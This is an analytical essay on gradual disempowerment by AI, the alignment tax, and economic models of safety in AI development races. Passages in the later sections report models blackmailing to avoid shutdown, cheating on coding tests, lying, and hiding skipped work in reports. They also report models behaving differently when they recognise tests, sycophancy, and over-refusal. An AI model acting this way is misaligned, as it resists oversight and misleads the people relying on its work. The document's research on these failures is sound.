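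Critch proposed a second mechanism. Inside a country that values human welfare, a business culture that cares only about growth might make the country more productive, and rival countries would then copy it. Groups with simple shared goals might also cooperate more easily than groups with complicated ones. Christiano asked for an example and offered a counterexample, in which American manufacturers that gave their production secrets to Chinese manufacturers would lose business to American companies that sold theirs. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. This mechanism is the weakest part of Critch's case, because companies that work for their shareholders would make that bargain too, so it doesn't explain why growth-obsessed companies would win.

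Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that governments would intervene. The United States, its allies and China make up a large part of the world economy and regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. He argued that truthful AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger, and that only a handful of governments would need to agree. Shulman conceded that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. Critch was less confident. In 2021, he estimated at least a 10% chance that a race between cultures to give up control over their technology would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. These were personal estimates, not based on a model or data set.

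### What would settle the disagreement

The outcome depends most on how much alignment slows companies' growth, and in particular on whether it does so once or continually. Take two equally large groups of companies that both grow by 20% a year. If one group stops growing for six months while it aligns its systems, then grows as fast as before, its share of their combined size falls from 50% to about 48% and stays there. If that group instead has to supervise its systems indefinitely, and this cuts its growth to 15% a year, its share falls to about 15% after 40 years. Christiano's objection works well in the first case. In the second, companies that look after people's interests still become richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy.

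Side effects can cause harm even if alignment is free. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can earn its owners 10 units by using a process that does 20 units of damage, spread evenly over the owners of all 1,000 companies. A company that uses the process earns its owners 10 units and does them only 0.02 units of damage. But if every company uses it, each company's owners gain 10 units and suffer 20. AI systems that obey their owners will run the process if told to maximise their own company's returns. The same systems could also help the owners negotiate a ban, as Christiano and Shulman expect. Intent alignment therefore helps with harms like pollution only if owners use it to reach agreements and somebody enforces them.

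Christiano's argument also assumes that the shares ultimately belong to people who receive the gains and can say how to spend them. If AI-run companies came to own most of one another's shares, the gains could circulate among companies without reaching any people. A more ordinary possibility is that people own the shares through funds they cannot direct or don't understand.

### Later critics and the authors' answers

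Critics have also raised Christiano's objection against Kulveit and colleagues. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people using AI to take power from everyone else. He doubts that it is as plausible a danger as power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup, though he accepts that competition makes both of those dangers worse. He also praises their paper's point that societies have so far favoured ideas that kept people productive, and therefore alive, and that this pressure on culture will disappear once AI makes human labour obsolete.

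The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers learn to align AI with its users, because people will voluntarily give AI systems more and more power.

Kulveit's main answer to Davidson is that AI systems will serve institutions, which are less aligned with people than they look. A government's AI systems would serve the government as an organisation, and its nominal leaders would sign what they were given. He compares these leaders to the British king, in whose name the tax authority still collects revenue that he has no say in spending. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't notice this and change the systems' goals. The history of the monarchy also doesn't clearly support Kulveit, because it looks more like a series of violent takeovers than a quiet loss of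 relevance. Charles I was executed and James II deposed in struggles with Parliament, and later kings gave up power knowing this.

The two sides also disagree about whether owning capital would protect people. Davidson expects people to have AI systems invest for them, much as they pay fund managers now. Kulveit replies that investors find it hard to keep their share of an economy during a technological upheaval, citing Beren Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025). Someone who owned shares in every listed company could still miss the growth of new private ones. One of Kulveit's co-authors noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their investment advice. Most AI systems couldn't buy those shares either, so the restriction better explains a growing gap between rich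 and poor investors than one between AI systems and people.

Property also depends on governments to enforce it, which Davidson points out is already true today. A co-author replies that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. In an economy without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Other critics note that companies and bureaucracies escaped ordinary people's control long before AI. Kulveit and his co-authors respond that these institutions still depend on people, who have to understand an order and be willing to carry it out. A government that wants to evict thousands of families needs officials and police officers who will do it, a limit that AI systems would remove.

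When critics asked why aligned AI systems wouldn't help people escape a race to the bottom, a co-author acknowledged that the paper hadn't addressed this directly. He thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. People may be fine if agreements are easy to reach, but otherwise they may enter the race knowingly. His position is close to Critch's, and he concedes that the danger is not inevitable.

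*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms behind Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. The assumption is questionable, since mass unemployment could bring strikes, unrest or a hostile government long before people became powerless. But a disruption would help people only if they used it to change the rules, and a government that feared falling behind other countries might respond by automating faster.

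### People who own no capital

Even if Christiano is right, only people who own investments are protected, and many people own very little. Suppose investments return 20% a year in a fast-growing AI economy and a person needs $20,000 a year to live on. Someone with $1 million earns $200,000 in the first year and can reinvest nine-tenths of it. Someone with $50,000 earns $10,000, has to sell investments to cover the rest, and runs out of money in the fourth year. Christiano's calculation about savings rates works only for people whose living costs are small compared with their wealth.

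*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a plan for AI-run, human-owned companies against the objection that they would speed up disempowerment. The paper argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that a human owner has little reason to let an AI system spend the company's assets on its own goals. That incentive protects people from the AI system only if the owner can see what the system is doing. It does nothing for people who own no part of the company, and the paper leaves other kinds of disempowerment to politics.

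If the economy grew fiftyfold, governments could afford to support everyone, because a 2% tax would raise as much as the entire economy produces today. Davidson thinks governments could tax AI income at more than 50% if they had to. The tax might be hard to collect, because an AI-run company could disguise its profits as running costs or move to a country with lower taxes.

The more serious doubt is whether governments would want to share the money. A government funded by taxes on workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI companies to a rentier state, which gets its money from oil or other natural resources and needs its citizens less. The paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and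 Oman, where governments have spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, because their rulers provide for citizens who have little say in how the country is run.

Norway has also grown rich from oil, but it remains a democracy with generous public services. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that people without capital would do better if they secured their claim while governments still needed their work. *Position* similarly calls on governments to tax AI use by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes, before they lose their incentive to do so.

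## When safety costs a company money and when it pays

The argument's second premise is that aligning AI systems, and checking that they are aligned, costs time or money. Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about how much. The cost varies with the kind of work, and some of this work brings in more money than it costs.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one that does the same job. Suppose alignment work adds $5 million and one month to a model's development and lowers its score on a coding test from 80 to 78. The tax is all three together, and to add them up the company has to put a price on the month and the two lost points.

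Researchers usually measure only the lost performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so it is 2 points in the example. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning tests and counts the tax as zero if the score stays level or rises. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how hard a method is to fit into a developer's existing training process, because developers are more likely to adopt methods that are easy to add.

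Early studies found that alignment training reduced models' other abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Huang and colleagues later trained a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also weakened its other abilities more. The survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss.

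Newer results suggest that developers can avoid much of the loss in ability that safety training can cause. Safety examples usually come from people or from a different model, so they may not resemble the model's own reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether this mismatch causes the loss. Rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own reasoning improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one set of examples and 21.2% with another, compared with ordinary training, and the model stayed as safe. Ordinary training harms reasoning a lot, so some loss may remain even after these gains. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a small model wrote its own safety examples and became safer than one trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, while reasoning about as well. *Alignment Pretraining* adds synthetic text to a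 model's initial training data and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

Some apparent losses of knowledge are refusals to answer. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested the cultural knowledge of 26 models and found that alignment training made them refuse sensitive questions more often, but the answers they did give were no less accurate. A model's size did not predict how much it over-refused. A refusal still hurts the developer if the customer had a good reason to ask, but it is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

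A model can also be both capable and hard to misuse. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Huawei researchers tested 32 models, and the three that best resisted attempts to draw out harmful answers were all reasoning models. This comparison doesn't measure the tax, because the models differ in many ways besides their safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that improving one must reduce the other.

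The tax can even be negative, depending on how performance is measured. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 that were trained on people's ratings of their answers. The training lowered scores on several standard tests, but people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A developer that skipped this training would have had a product that people liked less, even though it scored higher on those tests.

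Most of these measurements concern test scores and refusals. They don't include the cost of a safety team or of holding back a finished model. A frontier developer could therefore face a large alignment tax even if safety training did no damage to its model.

### Who suffers if a company skips the work

Whether a company will pay the tax depends on who would suffer from the faults it prevents.

| Who suffers | Example of a fault | The company's reason to prevent it |
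|---|---|---|
| The developer | A coding model deletes the developer's own files | Strong, because the company bears the loss |
| Its customers | A model claims to have finished work that it skipped | Strong if customers notice and can switch |
| Everyone else | A model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers | Weak unless the law or public anger makes the company pay |

Suppose a safety measure costs a company 10 and prevents expected harm worth 30, of which 6 would fall on customers and 24 on people who have no dealings with the company. The measure is worth 20 more than it costs. If the company bears a share *s* of the harm, the measure saves it 30*s*, so the company gains only if *s* is more than one third.

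Customers alone can't bring the share that high. Even if they understood the fault perfectly and spent 6 less because of it, the company would still save 4 by skipping the measure. It would buy the measure only if courts or regulators also made it pay for more than a sixth of the harm to outsiders.

Suppose instead that customers bear 24 of the harm and outsiders bear 6. The cost and total harm are the same as before, but the company will buy the measure without any legal pressure if lost sales reflect just over 40% of the harm to customers. Market pressure can therefore push the same company strongly to make its AI systems follow instructions but only weakly to stop them from hurting third parties.

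Faults can also hurt the whole industry. Bengio and colleagues warn that malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption, which gives developers a shared interest in avoiding scandals. But when one developer prevents a scandal, its rivals keep their customers too, so each developer gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

Cheaper safety methods can protect outsiders without any change in the law. If researchers cut the cost of the measure in the first example from 10 to 5, a company would buy it to avoid losing 6 in sales, which would also spare outsiders 24 of harm. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) urged researchers to create safety techniques good enough to give a developer a competitive advantage. He reasoned that frontier developers now work in several countries and that people are only as safe as the least safe model. This approach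 works best for methods that also improve the product. Most customers would not pay for a test that only finds out whether a model could help build a weapon.

### Competition among companies that use AI

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which companies do pay for accidents. One provider sells access to a language model to several client firms, which compete for the same consumers. The paper's example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. The chatbot cuts each agency's costs but sometimes gives customers bad legal advice, which damages the agency's reputation or brings a fine.

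The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each client decides how much further safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until consumers buy it all.

At each step, companies foresee how the later steps will go. A client's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *N* is the amount of safety training behind its version of the model. Here *a* is the cost with perfect training, *b* is the added cost of accidents without extra training, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the number of training examples the client adds and *n* is the number the provider supplies. ρ is less than 1 because the provider's examples fit each client's business less well than the client's own.

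Each client then aims for a total of *N* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β)), where λ is the price of a training example and *A* is how much profit the client loses when its cost per sale rises, and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. If the target is 100, the client adds 40 when the provider's work is worth 60, and only 20 when it is worth 80. More work by the provider makes the product safer only once that work is worth more than 100.

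Competition raises *A*. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The sales it takes are a gain for the client but only a transfer within the industry, so clients spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. If their products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable and β is 1, two clients will each aim for 15% more safety training than the level that maximises combined profit, and five clients will each aim for 53% more.

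However, more rivals don't necessarily make products safer. With five clients, each sells less and has less profit to protect, so each aims for about 17% less safety training than it would with only one rival. Their products end up less safe, even though they still overspend by the industry's standard. The effect can reverse in a market with many clients, because the provider's safety work benefits all of them. The provider may then do so much that the clients add none of their own, and each extra client gives it a reason to do more.

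Industry profit is also a low standard, since it ignores consumers. Tsoy's second standard adds consumers' gains from buying the products but not the harm that accidents do to them. With the same half-interchangeable products, the clients' target exceeds this standard only if there are at least eight clients. An extension of the model includes direct harm to consumers. Counting this harm usually calls for more safety training, but it can call for less if much of the harm is unavoidable, because safer products are cheaper and sell in larger numbers, which increases the unavoidable harm.

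The provider may do too little to make its model safe. In the basic model it bears none of the cost of accidents, and it profits from safety only through the higher fees clients will pay for a safer model. Its share of that gain depends on its bargaining power. If it captures half, charges a flat subscription and has a ρ of ½, it will supply only a quarter of the training examples that would maximise industry profit, provided clients would add some of their own in either case. The clients make up the difference, so the product is just as safe but the safety costs more. The product is less safe only if maximising industry profit would require the provider to go beyond the clients' target. The clients would be willing to pay jointly for the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee.

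Tsoy limits the model to ordinary errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophes. The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful and that client firms pay for their accidents. In the second half of the argument, however, the harm falls mostly on people who can't make anyone pay. An appendix considers several providers, but clients cannot easily switch between them, so the extra providers lower fees and leave safety spending unchanged. The model therefore shows how competition can encourage safety among companies that use AI, but it is of little use for studying frontier developers racing one another, which needs a different kind of model.

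### Whether competition has made AI more aligned

*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given AI developers powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. Rinehart wrote the essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. His main evidence is that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable. He credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress and names xAI as an exception.

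His essay quotes no scores, but *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), a post by the head of alignment at Anthropic, shows the trend in more detail. To produce a score, one AI system plays out a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, with the model under test and tries to get it to misbehave. A second AI system then judges the exchange. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much more aligned than the Claude models from May of that year, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

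Leike calls the scores very imperfect, though the best available. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic found training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to do so and removed it, after which the model recognised tests less often and behaved better. Leike concludes that test recognition explains little of the improvement in Anthropic's models, but he doesn't vouch for other companies' models. Anthropic also uses the scores to guide its training, so the scores may improve faster than behaviour the tests don't cover.

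Even if the improvement is real, competition may not have caused it. Companies were competing just as hard when they released the earlier models that worried Leike, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3, which often lied. xAI also sells in the same market as the companies that improved. Rinehart doesn't compare developers under strong and weak competition or examine whether better-aligned models won more customers, so better research could explain the trend equally well.

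Leike's account suggests that low cost is part of the explanation. A modest amount of new training material almost eliminated one serious fault, in which models took harmful actions such as blackmail to avoid being shut down. When a remedy is that cheap, a company needs little commercial reason to apply it. He expects the work to become harder once people can no longer understand what the models are doing. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes. As the title indicates, its graphs illustrate the author's impressions and don't plot data.

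Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early, exaggerated what they had done and played down problems. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated without making this clear. In one case, Opus 4.5 skipped substantial parts of a small research project and didn't say so in its report. When asked whether they had finished, the models typically admitted that they hadn't. The post draws mostly on one researcher's experience with unusually hard, long tasks, so typical customers probably see less of this.

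Its forecast separates faults by how easy they are to notice. The author gives a 70% chance that the specific problems will be much smaller within a year, since they make the product less useful. But he doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix the hard-to-measure versions, and expects similar behaviour to persist on work that even experts struggle to check. A customer who can't tell a thorough report from a merely convincing one will pay the same for both. In the worked example, the harm to customers, valued at 6, then costs the company nothing.

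### When customers reward the wrong thing

Customers may also prefer the less honest product. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

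El and Zou then trained each model in two ways. The first used only the winning versions, and the second also taught the model to predict the audience's reasons. They ran the trained models on 1,024 new items for each job and had GPT-4o check the results for false or harmful content. Human checks mostly agreed with GPT-4o, although it missed more of the messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

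The trained models usually won more often, and harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons. The largest jump was in Qwen's social media posts. After the second kind of training, Qwen beat its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time after the same training, and the share that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. El and Zou describe this as a 14% increase, but that is only about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

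The paper's headline comparisons also combine results from different experiments. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from the first training method with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from the second. The first method, which produced the larger sales gain, increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

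Success and deception didn't always rise together. The first method raised the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading from 0.9% to 1.4% but hardly changed its win rate. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populism rose again. Disinformation in campaign messages didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The experiment therefore suggests that the risk of competition making models dishonest varies with the audience and the task.

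El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This confirms that training on a simulated audience can produce text that people prefer. But the participants never received the products. A buyer who reads that a watch case is silicone and receives a plastic one can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabrication. Their experiment resembles markets where buyers rarely discover the truth, such as those for political messages and for advice whose results take years to appear.

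A real product went wrong in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as seeking people's approval by flattering or agreeing with them instead of giving better answers. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

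*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in detail how the company came to release the update. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

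OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. By the 27th, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. The next day, it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy and hold back models with behavioural problems, even ones users liked.

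OpenAI did not attribute the mistake to competition, but AI companies do compete partly for user approval. User ratings at first favoured the worse model, then complaints helped get it removed within days. The correction came quickly because the flattery was crude enough for people to notice. A milder version could have earned the same good ratings and remained in use.

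## Whether competing developers choose less safety than they would together

In Tsoy's model, companies compete for customers, and their accidents are small enough that they can pay for the damage. Frontier developers also compete to be first to develop a technology that some of their own leaders say could cause a catastrophe. Several researchers have modelled such a race. Their models differ in who bears the risk and what a developer can do about it, but each lets us compare the safety developers choose separately with the safety they would choose together.

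### Two teams in a race

Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and the probability that no disaster follows is that team's *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

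A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. The trailing team has two options:

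- It can overtake. Its own AI will then be safe with a probability just under *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ.
- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI will be safe with probability *s*, so defeat is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

Overtaking is better if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting its rival to overtake, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1.

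With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The trailing team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it has no reason to, because winning would then be worth just under 0.2 and losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

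When enmity is below 1, Δ/*e* is the safest of several equilibria. The trailing team could cut its safety further without becoming worse off, since it loses anyway, and the leader would then have to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

If the two teams could choose together, both would choose complete safety. The leader would still win. At an enmity of 0.5, its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the trailing team's from 0.2 to 0.5. However, the trailing team would gain by breaking the agreement, because it could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the trailing team gets nothing whether or not the leader is careful, so it has no reason to agree.

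### More rivals and more information

The size of the lead is partly luck. Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They then calculate the average chance of disaster when no team knows anyone's capability (including its own), when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these results:

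| Enmity and µ | Teams | Nobody's known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, safety is highest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does too. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other and how much capability matters.

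Later work is more favourable to openness. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually less dangerous when everyone's capability is public than when each side knows only its own. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. The second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning, so publishing capability results could make those races more dangerous.

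Adding teams to the 2013 race raises the chance of disaster in every row of the table, but it can lower that chance when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models a different kind of race and reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but the loosest restrictions chosen by any player determine the chance of a catastrophe that hits everyone. A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival lowers its own chance of winning without making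 anyone safer, so all players end up equally reckless. How reckless they are depends only on the player who most wants to win.

In this model, a lone developer is safest and two competing developers are the most dangerous number. When two developers are evenly matched, a little extra strength often changes who wins, but among ten it rarely does. By Polborn's formula, however, two is the most dangerous number only if the developer who most wants to win values winning no more than avoiding the catastrophe. If that developer values winning more, adding a third developer makes the race more dangerous.

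### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

The 2013 model treats safety as something that slows a team down, but doesn't include the resources the team puts into it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Moving resources from speed to safety makes the company's AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it delays AGI and lowers the company's chance of reaching it first.

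They find that fragmentation, or dividing the industry's fixed resources among more companies, shifts the total towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. To see why, suppose a company's chance of being first equals its share of all spending on speed. A company without rivals can't raise its chance of being first by spending 1% more, because it will be first anyway. With one equal rival, spending 1% more raises its chance by about 0.5%, and with four, by about 0.8%. The more rivals a company has, the more its extra speed serves to take the prize from another company.

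Polborn worked on both papers, so their disagreement over the number of developers comes from the models rather than from differing outlooks. His 2025 model has no budget, and careful companies give up only competitive strength. The 2026 model divides a fixed pool of resources, so each new company changes how the whole industry spends. To judge how dangerous a race is, one therefore needs to know the number of developers, whether new entrants bring their own computing power and staff or draw them away from existing companies, and how much a small lead is worth.

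Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, a company expects to gain from achieving AGI. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

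Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it, every company loses 100 in a catastrophe, and AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. Building it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so a company without rivals wouldn't try. Now suppose four companies are already racing to build it. A fifth company loses 20 on average if it stays out. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it gains 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 on average from the prize, so it loses only 18.4. Each company reasons the same way, and all five race, although each would be better off if nobody built AGI.

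This reasoning works only if joining adds little to the danger. If the fifth company's entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 22%, it would lose about 20.4 by joining, so it would stay out. A small developer can more plausibly excuse itself by saying that the catastrophe would happen anyway, but a leading developer can't use that excuse if its withdrawal would make the race noticeably slower or safer.

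The authors think their result could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. Such an executive could sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still expect to lose by slowing down alone. An executive who wanted rules that hurt smaller rivals could make the same public statements, so the statements don't establish which explanation is right.

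In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. Below a critical number, companies use the extra resources to make AGI safer, while above it the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Cutting every company's computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous if there were only a few companies, even though it would delay AGI. Proposals to reduce the number of companies through mergers rely on the same reasoning.

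Developers might still choose too little safety even if they decided together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into discounting (a preference for earlier profits), a shared hazard, and the contest with rivals. A joint decision would remove the contest and make developers count the harm they do to one another, but they would still prefer earlier profits and have little reason to count the harm to people outside the industry.

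### Launching early and waiting for others

A developer can also compete by launching a product before it has finished testing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each choose whether to launch an AI system in the first of two periods or wait until the second. Nobody knows at the start whether either system is safe. An early launch reveals the answer, and the company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. A company that waits can run a private test, which may be less reliable than a launch. The company that launches first gets a larger market share later.

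Suppose there is a 70% chance that both systems are safe and a 30% chance that both are unsafe. Private tests always reveal which. A company that launches early loses 1 on average, because the damages it might have to pay outweigh its early sales. If the systems are safe, the second-period market is worth 10. The companies split it equally if they launched at the same time, but a company that launched first keeps 8.

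| Expected profit (A, B) | B waits | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3.5, 3.5 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| **A launches early** | 4.6, 1.4 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Launching early is better for each company whatever the other does, so both launch early and each makes 2.5 instead of the 3.5 it would make if both waited. They learn nothing beyond what they would have learned from their own tests. If the first company to launch kept only 6 of the 10, launching early against a rival that waited would be worth −1 + 0.7 × 6 = 3.2, which is less than 3.5, and both companies would wait.

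Choi and colleagues find that this race to the bottom is more likely when the two systems resemble each other, as they may if developers build them with similar methods. A head start is most valuable if the rival also has a safe product to sell. If the rival's system turns out to be unsafe, the company gets the market even without rushing. In some cases, a company launches early only because it expects its rival to, and both would wait if they trusted each other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out, and it resembles the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt.

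Competition can also make companies launch later than would be best for the industry as a whole. If private tests are unreliable and the systems are similar, a rival's launch is the best test available, and a company that waits can see the result without launching its own system. The companies might make more money in total by launching early, but one or both wait for the other to take the risk. As the probability that the systems are unsafe increases, the outcome changes from a race to the bottom to too few early launches. When the probability is high enough, neither company launches early, which is also what they would choose together.

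Too few early launches cost the companies money but don't necessarily hurt the public. The paper finds that if a catastrophe would do enough damage to society, waiting is usually best for everyone. In that case, waiting to free-ride on a rival's launch does no harm as long as no rival launches.

Even a company without rivals may launch at the wrong time. The paper shows that its timing will match the public's interest only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does equals the ratio of customers' gains to its profit. If customers gain twice as much as the company makes in profit, it should pay for one third of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would lead it to wait too long, because it receives only part of the benefit.

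The model fits faults that people notice and companies can reverse, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. It fits poorly if the first launch causes permanent damage, or if users can't recognise an unsafe system. In those cases a launch is not a useful test, and withdrawing the product comes too late.

### People playing the race

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a racing game for money. Their main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps.

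Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in every round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

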